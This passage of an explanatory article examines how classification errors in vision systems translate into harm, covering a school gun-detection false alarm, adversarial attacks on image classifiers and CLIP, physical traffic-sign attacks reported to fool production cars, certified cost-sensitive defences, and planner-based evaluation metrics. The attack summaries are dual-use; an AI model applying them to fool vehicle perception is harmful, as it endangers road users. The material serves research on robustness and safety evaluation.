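The principal wrote in a letter to families that the district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal, who reportedly hadn't realised that the alert had been cancelled, reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local police. The police therefore arrived even though people had already corrected the wrong label.

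The case fits the claim that cross-category errors are dangerous, since a crisp packet and a gun are far apart on almost any semantic tree, but that distance explains little of the harm. If the system had mistaken a toy gun or a phone for a real gun, the police would have received much the same report and might have taken longer to recognise the mistake.

The error also overstated the danger, which is usually the less harmful kind of mistake on the road. But a false alarm about a gun can send armed officers to an unarmed person they expect to be armed. Missing a real gun could still be far worse, so a school can't solve the problem just by making the system less sensitive.

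How often each error occurs matters as well as how bad it is. Suppose a school's cameras check 10,000 handheld objects a day and mistake one harmless object in 100,000 for a gun, and a real gun appears once in ten years. Over 180 school days a year, the cameras would raise about 180 false alarms for every real gun. These rates are invented, but guns are so rare among the things students carry that even a very accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. Careful human review can make nearly all of these false alarms harmless, provided everyone who might act on an alert learns what the review found.

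A widely reported error in football did far less damage. During a Scottish match between Inverness Caledonian Thistle and Ayr United in October 2020, an automatic camera repeatedly mistook a linesman's bald head for the ball. This was clearly a cross-category error, since it confused part of a person with an object. The camera followed the linesman, so people watching at home missed some of the play.

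### Similar appliances and containers at home

A household robot could do harm by confusing two things in the same category. A bottle of water and a bottle of drain cleaner are both containers, but a robot that confuses them could poison someone when it pours a drink. An oven and a microwave are both kitchen appliances, but a metal tray should only go in the oven. Mistaking the drain cleaner for a vase would be an error across categories, but it might be safer because the robot has no reason to pour a drink from a vase.

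These examples are hypothetical, and there seems to be little measured evidence on how often household robots make such mistakes or what the consequences are. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a related problem, whether a model recognises that an instruction would be dangerous in a particular room. Sixteen vision-language models looked at pictures of homes, mostly computer-generated, and judged whether it was safe to carry out an instruction there. Each picture came with one safe instruction and one unsafe one. For example, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill beside the curtains could start a fire.

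The main comparison covered 13 of the models and left out three from Google, because related models were used to make the test. On average, the 13 approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but caught only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. They judged both instructions correctly for 24.1% of the pictures, which is about what coin flips would achieve. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

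Lu and colleagues traced most of the errors to details that the models missed or failed to connect with the instruction, such as the curtains. A robot could label the candle, the windowsill and the curtains correctly and still start the fire. The test doesn't measure whether the models labelled the objects correctly, so it can't show how often confusing two containers or appliances would matter.

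## What happens when someone causes the errors on purpose?

The error rates in a confusion matrix are no longer a good guide once someone alters images to cause errors, because that person can aim for the most damaging mistake. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example, and the change is usually too slight for a person to notice.

In a typical laboratory test, the attacker knows exactly how the network works and can change every colour value in the image by a small amount, such as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The conclusions we can draw about safety depend on which wrong labels count as a success.

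### Any wrong label or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any label other than the original one, while a targeted attack must make it give the label the attacker chose. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) notes that targeted attacks generally need larger changes to the image and take longer.

An untargeted attack tends to produce whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. Suppose a network gives a picture of a bus a probability of 0.70 for "bus", 0.29 for "truck" and 0.01 for "pedestrian". A small change to the picture may make "truck" the most probable label. The tester then records a success and moves on to the next picture, without finding out whether a different change would have produced "pedestrian".

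Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied which wrong classes networks assign to images altered to fool them. From 19,025 ImageNet pictures that seven networks all labelled correctly, they made 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. This is called transfer, and it matters because a real attacker may not have access to the network under attack.

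In 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the fooled network's five most probable labels for the unaltered picture. The correct label took one of those five places, so the error landed on one of only four others, out of 999 possible wrong labels. The errors also mostly stayed within groups of related classes:

| Original picture | Classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected if wrong labels were random |
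|---|---|---|---|
| Any organism | 410 | 90.0% | 41% |
| Dog or other canine | 130 | 84.6% | 13% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 6% |
| Snake | 17 | 53.1% | 2% |

One of the two attacks could change colour values by up to 38 out of 255, which is a lot by the standards of this research, so a tight limit on the changes doesn't explain why the errors stayed close in meaning to the correct labels.

Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many of these apparently successful attacks only cause plausible mix-ups. They ask whether confusing two brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign and causing a crash, and it clearly shouldn't. But errors within a category can still be harmful, as when a system confuses two kinds of snake or two speed limits.

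Networks trained to resist attacks show the same pattern. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 19 such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The errors were mainly between cats and dogs, cars and trucks, planes and ships, deer and frogs, and deer and birds. All five pairs are within-category if the superclasses are "animal" and "vehicle".

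### Attacks that have to leave the category

Ma and colleagues, whose pedestrian and car opened the discussion of the claim, wanted a test that counts only errors across categories. They define a hierarchical adversarial example by four conditions:

1. The network labels the original image correctly.
2. A person can't tell the altered image from the original. (In practice, the change stays below a fixed size.)
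3. The network labels the altered image wrongly.
4. The wrong label belongs to a different superclass from the true one.

The first three conditions define an ordinary adversarial example, and the fourth is their addition. To see why the fourth condition was needed, they measured how many errors stayed in the right superclass, with and without an untargeted attack. They used CIFAR-10 with two superclasses, and CIFAR-100 with 20 superclasses of five classes each. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images, and TRADES, a related method, penalises it if its output changes under attack.

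| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 80.0% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 75.6% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| TRADES | 77.4% | 77.1% | 34.8% | 38.2% |

Ma and colleagues compare these shares with the chance of picking the right superclass at random, which is 50% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. A random wrong label is a fairer baseline, because a wrong label can't be the true class. It would stay in the superclass about 47% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 4% on CIFAR-100. The observed shares are well above both baselines.

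They conclude that an untargeted attack hardly changes how likely an error is to cross categories. That is roughly right for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 shares are doubtful, because the accuracies that the same paper reports for these networks imply that a smaller share of errors stayed within the correct superclass, about 25% to 35% on unaltered images and 20% to 25% under attack. By those figures, the attack pushed a larger share of errors into other superclasses.

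For a harder test, they ran a targeted attack on each image, trying each class outside the true superclass in turn until one worked or none were left. They also built a network meant to resist this attack. One part predicts only the superclass, and a separate part for each superclass predicts the exact class within it. The network multiplies the two probabilities to get its final answer.

These are the results on CIFAR-10. The first two percentage columns show superclass accuracy, and the last shows the share of images on which every targeted attempt failed.

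| Network | Unaltered | Untargeted attack | Attack aimed outside the superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard training | 98.9% | 79.7% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 97.5% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Ordinary, TRADES | 95.7% | 88.2% | 79.8% |
| Coarse-then-fine, standard training | 98.4% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| Coarse-then-fine, adversarial training | 95.6% | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Coarse-then-fine, TRADES | 94.5% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

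The most striking result is in the top row, where the ordinary network had no protection against the errors that the paper calls severe. Under the untargeted attack, it kept four labels in five within the right superclass. But when the attacker tried to push labels into the wrong superclass, the attack succeeded on every image.

Which design is better also depends on the test. With adversarial training, the coarse-then-fine network is one percentage point worse under the untargeted attack and 7.5 points better under the targeted one. That gain comes with a drop in the network's accuracy on the exact class of unaltered images, from 84.3% to 79.8%.

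On the full CIFAR-100, the design hardly helped. Under the strongest targeted attack it improved resistance from 24.0% to 24.4% with adversarial training and from 28.8% to 28.9% with TRADES. The test used 1,000 images, so these gains amount to four images and one image. Meanwhile, accuracy on the exact class of unaltered images fell by about ten points. (On a 25-class subset of CIFAR-100, the gain was much larger, at around ten points.)

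Part of the difficulty may come from multiplying the coarse and fine scores. Suppose the coarse part gives 0.55 to "vehicle" and 0.45 to "animal". If the fine parts then give 0.5 to "car" among vehicles and 0.9 to "dog" among animals, the final scores are about 0.28 for "car" and 0.41 for "dog". The system outputs "dog" although its coarse part gave "vehicle" the higher score. An attacker can therefore cause an error across categories even when the coarse part ranks the correct superclass highest, by making the fine part for the wrong superclass give one class a very high score.

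Another of their experiments shows that running only the easier, untargeted test can lead someone to choose the wrong network. They trained two small networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images, one with an extra penalty for giving probability to classes outside the true superclass. Under the standard untargeted attack, the network with the penalty had better superclass accuracy, 87.4% compared with 84.1%. But it resisted the targeted attack on only 22.3% of images, compared with 77.4% for the other network.

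Even the targeted results are upper limits on how well a network resists attack, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. For example, one of the 19 networks in Schwinn and colleagues' study was 52% accurate under a common form of attack and less than 8% accurate under their improved version.

### The costliest error may stay inside the category

A hierarchical test doesn't measure harm. It counts a cat labelled as a truck as a severe success for the attacker, but a 30 speed-limit sign read as 80 doesn't count at all if both signs are in the same superclass.

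Suppose someone wants a car to misread signs for 30. These success rates and costs are invented:

| Label the attacker aims for | Signs on which it works | Cost of the error | Average cost per sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 50 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Advertising board | 40% | 2 | 0.8 |
| Speed limit 80 | 60% | 50 | 30 |

A test with an untargeted attack would mostly produce the easiest label, 50, so the average harm would look small. The harm would also look small in a test where the attack has to leave the superclass, which would turn some signs into advertising boards. An attacker who wants to hurt someone aims for 80 and does over 30 times as much harm as either test would show.

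In terms of the cost matrix, let $A$ be the set of labels that the attacker can cause for a given image of class $i$. The harm to plan for is

$$\max_{j \in A} K_{ij},$$

the cost of the worst label in that set. The expected cost in the earlier section weighted each error by how often it happens by itself. Here that frequency drops out, because the attacker chooses the error. A confusion that almost never occurs in ordinary driving can be the one that matters most.

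Most measures of an attack's damage use semantic distance instead of the consequences of the errors. Shamsabadi and colleagues divided ImageNet into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and designed an attack to make a classifier assign each picture to a different group. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) argues that evading an exact ImageNet label is often too easy, and requires the attack to evade a more abstract label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes the WordNet distance between classes in its measure of how threatening a change to an image is.

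Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, measure attacks with a score from 0 to 1. The score ranks the other classes by their similarity to the true class, based on the attacked network's own weights, then averages the ranks of the labels the network gives after the attack. A score of 0 means that every label was still correct, and 1 means that every label was as far from the true class as possible. An attack that always produced the nearest wrong label on ImageNet would score about 0.001. Filus and Cruz-Duarte describe higher scores as greater severity, but reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 will score near 0 if the network's weights make speed-limit signs very similar to each other.

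One study measured how much harder it is to make a network predict a distant label than a close one. It tested five kinds of attack on three ImageNet networks, choosing the target labels with WordNet (by Wu-Palmer similarity) or with one of three language or image-text models. Depending on how the targets were chosen, the attacks succeeded on average 46% to 56% of the time for the closest label and 39% to 44% for the most distant. So distance gives some protection, but not much. These averages combine strong and weak attacks, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

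### Protecting the pairs that matter

If some confusions do far more harm than others, it makes sense to defend against the most harmful ones first. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) proposes a way to measure and train for this. Someone assigns each confusion a cost in a matrix, and training puts the most weight on preventing the confusions with the highest costs. Those with a cost of 0 are ignored.

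Their method can produce a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change below a given size can cause a particular image to receive a particular wrong label. A certificate is stronger evidence than the failure of a known attack because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Images without a certificate may or may not be vulnerable.

Here are some of their results on CIFAR-10, compared with a network trained to resist all confusions equally:

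| Confusion to block | Images without a certificate, equal training | Images without a certificate, cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| Frog labelled as bird | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| Cat labelled as plane | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Any animal labelled as any vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| Any vehicle labelled as any animal | 12.1% | 8.0% |

Accuracy on unaltered images went up slightly in all four cases. Protection improved most for single pairs, as one would expect, because the training can concentrate on one confusion instead of 24. It didn't matter that frogs and birds are both animals. The method can protect a pair within a category as easily as a pair across categories, if someone has marked that confusion as serious.

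Zhang and Evans show this with handwritten digits. They imagine a forger who alters the amount on a cheque, and set the cost of raising a digit to the square of the difference, so changing a 3 to a 4 costs 1 and changing a 1 to a 9 costs 64. A measure based on categories would treat these errors alike, because they all confuse one digit with another. Training with these costs cut the average cost that the certificates couldn't rule out from 2.25 to 0.95.

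(That average adds up the costs of every wrong label that the certificates leave open for an image. A real attacker can cause only one label at a time, so it overstates the worst case when several costly labels are open.)

The networks were small and the permitted changes tiny, at most 2 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks. Their system adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy, and gives the label that wins most often. If $p_A$ is the share of copies that get the winning label and $p_j$ is the share that get label $j$, then no change smaller than

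$$r_j = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_j)\right]$$

can make $j$ the winner. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is its total length over all pixels. The system has to estimate the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

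Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels noisy copies of a picture "pedestrian" 60% of the time, "road worker" 39% and "car" 1%. The guarantee against "road worker" covers changes up to 0.13, and the one against "car" covers changes up to 0.64. An ordinary certificate would give only the smaller figure, because it has to cover every wrong label. If a vehicle leaves the same amount of space around pedestrians and road workers, that figure badly understates how large a change is safe.

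In one test on CIFAR-10, Xin and colleagues protected images of one class against one wrong label, for changes up to 0.5. Four standard methods certified between 50% and 58% of the images, while their own training method certified 92.4% with about the same overall accuracy. The standard methods certified up to 80% when they gave these images more weight.

Their test on skin lesions is closer to real use, and the results are much more worrying. They weighted labelling a malignant lesion as benign ten times as heavily as the reverse. Their method certified 34.4% of the cost-sensitive images, apparently the malignant ones, compared with 21.1% for the best standard method. But even with no attack, it recognised only 41.3% of malignant lesions, so it would miss more than half of the cancers.

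### Vision-language models and real road signs

Newer models that match pictures with text have the same weakness as Ma's networks. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested versions of CLIP, a widely used model of this kind. Earlier researchers had trained these versions to resist attacks on exact classes. The models resisted poorly when the attacks targeted the next level up, where "horse" and "zebra" are both "equine". Many of the altered images also made the models get the exact class wrong.

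Their defence trains the model against attacks on several levels of the class tree at once, and they report that it beats earlier methods on 15 datasets. It gives the most weight to the exact classes and less to each broader level. On a tree with four levels above the classes, the broadest level gets a fifth of the weight of the exact classes. This is nearly the opposite of the weighting that the claim about categories would imply. Where a dataset had no tree, they asked ChatGPT for one and checked it by hand. This is quick, but the resulting tree is based on meaning and contains no information about harm.

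Attacks on physical objects are harder than attacks on image files because the altered object has to work at different distances and angles from the camera. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale test of published sign attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier laboratory work had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store signs by location, so a brief misreading may not change what the car reports.

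A year later, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported a 97% success rate on production cars. Drivers took each car past an altered sign ten times, with the car's memory of earlier runs cleared. The cars' displays showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign, as the attackers intended. The test recorded only what the cars displayed, so it doesn't show whether any car would have changed its speed.

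Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, use categories to defend sign classifiers. They determine a sign's shape from lidar, then let the classifier choose only among signs of that shape. In their example, stickers make an image classifier classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but the lidar still shows an octagon. To cause that error with the defence in place, the attacker would have to change the sign's shape, which people would notice.

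These categories are based on a feature that is hard to fake, and the defence is good at stopping errors that cross them. An attacker can still choose any label within a category, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge. In a country where speed-limit signs are round, a 30 and an 80 have the same shape, so the check does not prevent one from being mistaken for the other.

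## Which measurements link classification errors to what the system does?

The usual scores for perception systems don't involve a planner. For a classifier, engineers report accuracy, the share of objects with the right label. For a detector they report mean average precision, which combines precision (the share of reported objects that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector found). Lowering the confidence that a detection needs usually raises recall and reduces precision. The average precision for one class adds up the precision $p_k$ at each setting $k$, weighted by how much the recall $r_k$ has grown since the setting before:

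$$AP = \sum_k p_k\,(r_k - r_{k-1}).$$

Averaging this over all classes gives the mean average precision.

A wrong label lowers this score almost regardless of which wrong class the detector chose. *Deep object detection for waterbird monitoring using aerial imagery* (2022) gives the standard rule that a detection is correct only if its confidence is high enough, its box overlaps the real object enough, and its class is right. Labelling a pedestrian as a car therefore counts as one missed object and one false detection, and so does labelling a bus as a car. The study needed a separate confusion matrix to show which birds the detector confused.

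Mean average precision can even penalise the milder error more, because it weights every class equally, however common the class is. If a test set has 1,000 pedestrians and 10 buses, mislabelling one pedestrian lowers pedestrian recall by 0.1 percentage points, while mislabelling one bus lowers bus recall by 10 percentage points.

The score also doesn't depend on where an object is. It penalizes missing a parked car far down the road as much as missing one braking just ahead.

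### Weighting objects by their relevance

One remedy is to give more weight to objects that the car might hit. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, calculate three quantities for each object: its distance from the car, how close it will come if both keep their current velocity, and how long it will take to get there. Each quantity $x$ becomes a score between 0 and 1,

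$$\kappa_x = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{x^2}{Z^2}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a cutoff chosen by the user. The object's weight, which they call its criticality, combines the three scores:

$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t).$$

Suppose the cutoffs are 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds. A vehicle 15 metres away that will pass within 10 metres in 4 seconds scores 0.75 on all three, so its weight is 1 − 0.25³, or 0.98. If the same vehicle were moving away, the last two scores would be 0 and its weight would be 0.75.

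These weights replace simple counts in precision and recall. The safety-weighted recall is roughly the share of the total weight that the detector found:

$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{\text{found}} \kappa'}{\sum_{\text{found}} \kappa + \sum_{\text{missed}} \kappa}.$$

Here $\kappa$ uses the object's real position and velocity, and $\kappa'$ uses the detector's estimates. A matching precision metric gives more weight to false detections close to the car or in its path, since these could make it brake unnecessarily.

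Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of cutoffs. The weighted ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations when detections had to be within half a metre of a real object to count as a match, and in 1,425 when they could be up to four metres away.

This change is smaller than it sounds, because many of the detectors were nearly tied. Under the loose rule, the seven lidar-based detectors had ordinary scores between 0.852 and 0.889. In one combination, picked because the two rankings differed so much, the best detector by the ordinary score dropped to fourth, but it was only 0.0002 behind second place.

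This experiment covered only cars, so it didn't test class confusion. The formula also has no term for class, so a pedestrian and a van with the same position and velocity get the same weight. In a test limited to cars, labelling a pedestrian as a car would count as a false detection. That would lower the precision score, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi use for reliability, but it wouldn't change the safety score, because the test doesn't count missed pedestrians.

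*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) weights each object using its true type, multiplying its criticality $C$ by the severity $I$ of a possible collision, so $W = C \times I$. For vehicles, criticality depends mainly on the time to a collision or near miss. It is almost 1 for a collision one second away, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and almost 0 at four seconds. For pedestrians, criticality is 1 whenever the car is within about five or six metres of someone walking at normal speed, because a pedestrian can change direction abruptly.

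EPSM estimates severity using statistical models of real crashes. The pedestrian model uses impact speed and the person's age. If its speeds are in km/h, a 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h has about a 5% chance of dying and an 80% chance of at least a serious injury, which EPSM converts to a severity of 0.64. The vehicle model uses relative speed and the direction of impact. In the final object score, EPSM gives the worst error 16 times the weight of an ordinary one, so that many good detections don't offset a single disastrous miss. It then combines this score with one for lane detection.

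In one simulated crash, the detector missed a car coming from the left at a junction. EPSM's object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the cars approached each other. But the F1 score, which averages precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector had found nearly everything else.

EPSM still doesn't measure class confusion. Gamerdinger and colleagues simulated missed objects and inaccurate boxes but no wrong labels, and the formula has no term for the predicted label. A pedestrian labelled as a car must therefore count either as detected, with no penalty, or as missed, with the same penalty as an undetected pedestrian. EPSM supplies only one value for each row of the cost matrix, but comparing wrong labels requires a value for each cell.

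### Comparing the plans

Another way to assess how much an error matters is to run a planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much the plan changes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) did this in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, using a neural network trained to plan on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes.

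For each moment up to four seconds ahead, the network gives a probability that the car will be in each cell of a grid. Let $p^*(x)$ be the probability of cell $x$ when the network receives the true objects, and $p(x)$ the probability when it receives the detected ones. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) is

$$PKL = \sum_{t} \sum_{x} p_t^*(x) \log \frac{p_t^*(x)}{p_t(x)}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the two plans are identical, and it grows quickly when the detected objects make the right path seem unlikely. For example, suppose that at a single moment the planner can either drive on or stop, and with the true objects it gives these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If a false detection changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If it reverses them to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76.

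Philion and colleagues showed people pairs of flawed detections of the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. They chose pairs that PKL ranked differently from the nuScenes detection score, a standard measure built on mean average precision. In 79% of 730 responses, people's choices matched PKL's ranking. This is decent evidence that PKL captures something about danger, although some comments suggested that not everyone had understood the task. The flaws included missed objects, false detections, and errors in position, direction and size, but no wrong labels.

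In fact, this version of PKL can hardly respond to a wrong label. The planner's input consists of three map layers and five snapshots of the detected objects from above, covering the last two seconds. Each snapshot records only whether an object occupies a cell, without its class. If perception labels a pedestrian as a car but draws the box correctly, the input is the same and the PKL is 0. To this planner, all classes are action-equivalent. (A wrong label could still have an indirect effect if it led the detector to draw a car-sized box around a person.)

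A planner that receives classes would remove this limitation, but other objections apply to any score of this kind. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) calculated PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL and mean average precision ranked the entries similarly overall (correlation 0.93), but their rankings matched only loosely among the stronger detectors (0.47).

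Some of the difference comes from the scenes. At night, one detector's mean average precision fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. A better PKL can therefore result from easier scenes rather than better perception. They also point out that the planner isn't given the car's route, so it can't determine whether the car should turn at a junction.

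*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL-divergence because KL-divergence assumes some randomness in the planner or the data. A planner that always returns a single path assigns that path all the probability, so if the detected objects shift the path by even one cell, the formula divides by zero. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) avoids this problem by smoothing the probabilities, and obtains an upper bound that depends on the squared distance between the two planned paths.

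Li and Yang (2023) argue in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that the distance between planned paths is a poor measure of harm. A car that takes a wide detour around a nonexistent traffic cone changes its path a lot but loses only a few seconds, while a much smaller swerve can make it hit a real cone.

Their alternative, TIP, uses the planner's own utilities, the numbers it assigns to outcomes when choosing between actions. If $u(i,a)$ is the utility of action $a$ when the object is of class $i$, $a^*$ is the best action for the true class $i$, and $j$ is the predicted label, their score for a wrong label becomes

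$$TIP = \min_a \Big( \big[u(j,a^*) - u(j,a)\big] - \big[u(i,a^*) - u(i,a)\big] \Big).$$

The first bracket is the best action's apparent advantage over an alternative given the wrong label, and the second is its real advantage. TIP reports the largest drop from the real to the apparent advantage. An error that changes none of these comparisons scores 0 and is called "planning-invariant", a concept close to action equivalence.

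In one test of PKL and TIP, a car travelling at 14 metres per second failed to detect a stationary vehicle ahead. The car needed about 30 metres to stop. PKL rated the error as worse the closer the vehicle was, but TIP rated it worst at 30 metres. Detecting the vehicle at that distance would have been just enough to prevent a crash, whereas at 20 or 25 metres the car would have crashed anyway.

TIP has its own weakness, which appears with the costs from the earlier worked example. Slowing down had a cost of 1 for any object, and keeping speed had a cost of 100 for a pedestrian and 0 for a vehicle. The table assumes that the boxes are correct, that the planner treats each label as certain, and that its utilities are the negatives of these costs.

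| Error | PKL, planner without classes | TIP | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car labelled as bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian labelled as car | 0 | −100 | 99 |
| Car labelled as pedestrian | 0 | −100 | 1 |

TIP separates the harmless confusion from the others. But it gives the same score to the error that could kill someone and the one that makes the car slow down needlessly, because it measures how far the wrong label distorts the planner's comparison, and that distortion is 100 units in both cases. To measure the added harm, one has to calculate the harm from the car's chosen action given the object that was really there.

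Li and Yang asked ten drivers to judge pairs of real perception errors that TIP and PKL ranked differently. The drivers agreed with TIP 61% of the time. Li and Yang warn that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that engineers should verify the planner first. None of these studies reports a test that changes only the labels.

Planner-based scores can also test whether relevance weights are useful. In *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi concede that there was little evidence that identifying the most relevant objects makes driving safer. They discarded detections with low predicted relevance and found that PKL improved. This gives the weights some support, but a plan closer to the reference isn't necessarily safer.

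### Calculating the probability of failure

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) combines the confusion matrix with the rules that control the car to calculate how likely the car is to obey a safety requirement. Of the methods here, this one deals most directly with wrong labels.

Let $s$ be the car's state, meaning its position and speed. At each step, perception gives the object a label $j$, and the controller moves the car to a new state $g(s,j)$. As before, $R_{ij}$ is the share of class $i$ objects that the classifier labels $j$.

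For a given label, the controller always makes the same move. So the car goes from $s$ to $s'$ exactly when the label is one of those that trigger this move. The object gets only one label at a time, so the probabilities of these labels add up:

$$\Pr(s \to s' \mid i) = \sum_{j:\; g(s,j)=s'} R_{ij}.$$

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that break the requirement. Standard software can calculate this for very large chains.

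Now suppose that two labels, $j$ and $k$, trigger the same move in every state. Both $R_{ij}$ and $R_{ik}$ then belong to the same sum. If a new classifier gives label $j$ more often by some amount $\varepsilon$ and label $k$ less often by the same amount, the sum becomes

$$(R_{ij}+\varepsilon) + (R_{ik}-\varepsilon) = R_{ij}+R_{ik}.$$

No transition probability changes, so the probability of failure doesn't change either. The proof holds whatever $j$ and $k$ mean, whether "car" and "bus" or "deer" and "sofa".

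In Badithela and colleagues' example, a car approaches a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The road is a row of cells, and the car's speed is the number of cells it covers per step. Its speed can change by at most one per step. The car must stop in the cell just before that stretch if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop in that cell otherwise.

Suppose there is a pedestrian and the car starts at speed 10. It has just enough room to stop if it slows down at every one of ten steps. The classifier gives the pedestrian these labels:

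| Label | Probability | Steps 1 to 9 | Step 10, at speed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | Slows by 1 | Stops |
| Object | 2/15 | Slows by 1 | Keeps moving |
| Empty | 3/15 | Speeds up, or stays at top speed | Speeds up |

During the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "object" trigger the same move, so the car slows with probability 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15. At the last step only "pedestrian" will do. The probability that the car stops where it should is

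$$\left(\frac{12}{15}\right)^{9} \times \frac{10}{15} \approx 0.089.$$

(The paper prints 0.895, which is ten times too high.)

Most category trees separate people from things, so labelling the pedestrian as an object is an error across categories. In this example, the error does no damage for nine steps and causes a failure at the tenth, so no single number for this confusion would be right for the whole approach. The label "empty" is in effect a missed detection, and the chain can include it like any other label.

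Changing the label probabilities shows how badly accuracy can mislead:

| Classifier | "Pedestrian" | "Object" | "Empty" | Stops correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 9% |
| "Object" errors corrected | 12/15 | 0 | 3/15 | 11% |
| "Empty" errors turned into "object" errors | 10/15 | 5/15 | 0 | 67% |

The second classifier recognises pedestrians 80% of the time instead of 67%, but the car performs hardly any better. The third is no more accurate than the original, but the car stops correctly seven times as often because the classifier's remaining errors no longer prevent the car from slowing down in time.

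Badithela and colleagues found that tuning a classifier to miss fewer pedestrians also makes the car more likely to stop when there is no pedestrian, so no setting was best for every requirement.

A failure here means that the system broke a requirement, and it may not hurt anyone. The pedestrian never leaves the pavement, and stopping one cell too early also counts as a failure. Calculating expected harm from these probabilities requires specifying how much harm each kind of failure does.

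### Errors that last

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps together assumes that each label is independent of the others. Suppose the classifier gets 10% of video frames wrong, and the car can recover unless three frames in a row are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that three given frames are all wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the cause of the first error persists and makes the next two frames wrong as well, the probability is 0.1, a hundred times higher.

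Real errors are probably somewhere in between. Frames a fraction of a second apart show almost the same picture, so a dark coat or low sun that causes one error will often cause the next. If $\rho$ is the chance that a wrong frame is followed by another, the probability of three wrong frames in a row is $0.1\rho^2$, which is 0.025 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 0.081 when $\rho$ is 0.9.

Assuming that errors are independent from step to step makes a system look too safe when only a run of errors causes a failure, and too dangerous when a single error is enough. The car approaching the pavement is an example of the second case, because it needs a suitable label at all ten steps. If the first label persisted, the car would stop correctly whenever that label was "pedestrian", which is 67% of the time, compared with 9% under independence.

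The chain can allow for persistence if its state includes the last label as well as the car's position and speed. Let $T_i(j,j')$ be the share of times that label $j$ on an object of class $i$ is followed by label $j'$. Then

$$\Pr\big((s,j) \to (s',j') \mid i\big) = T_i(j,j') \quad \text{if } g(s,j') = s',$$

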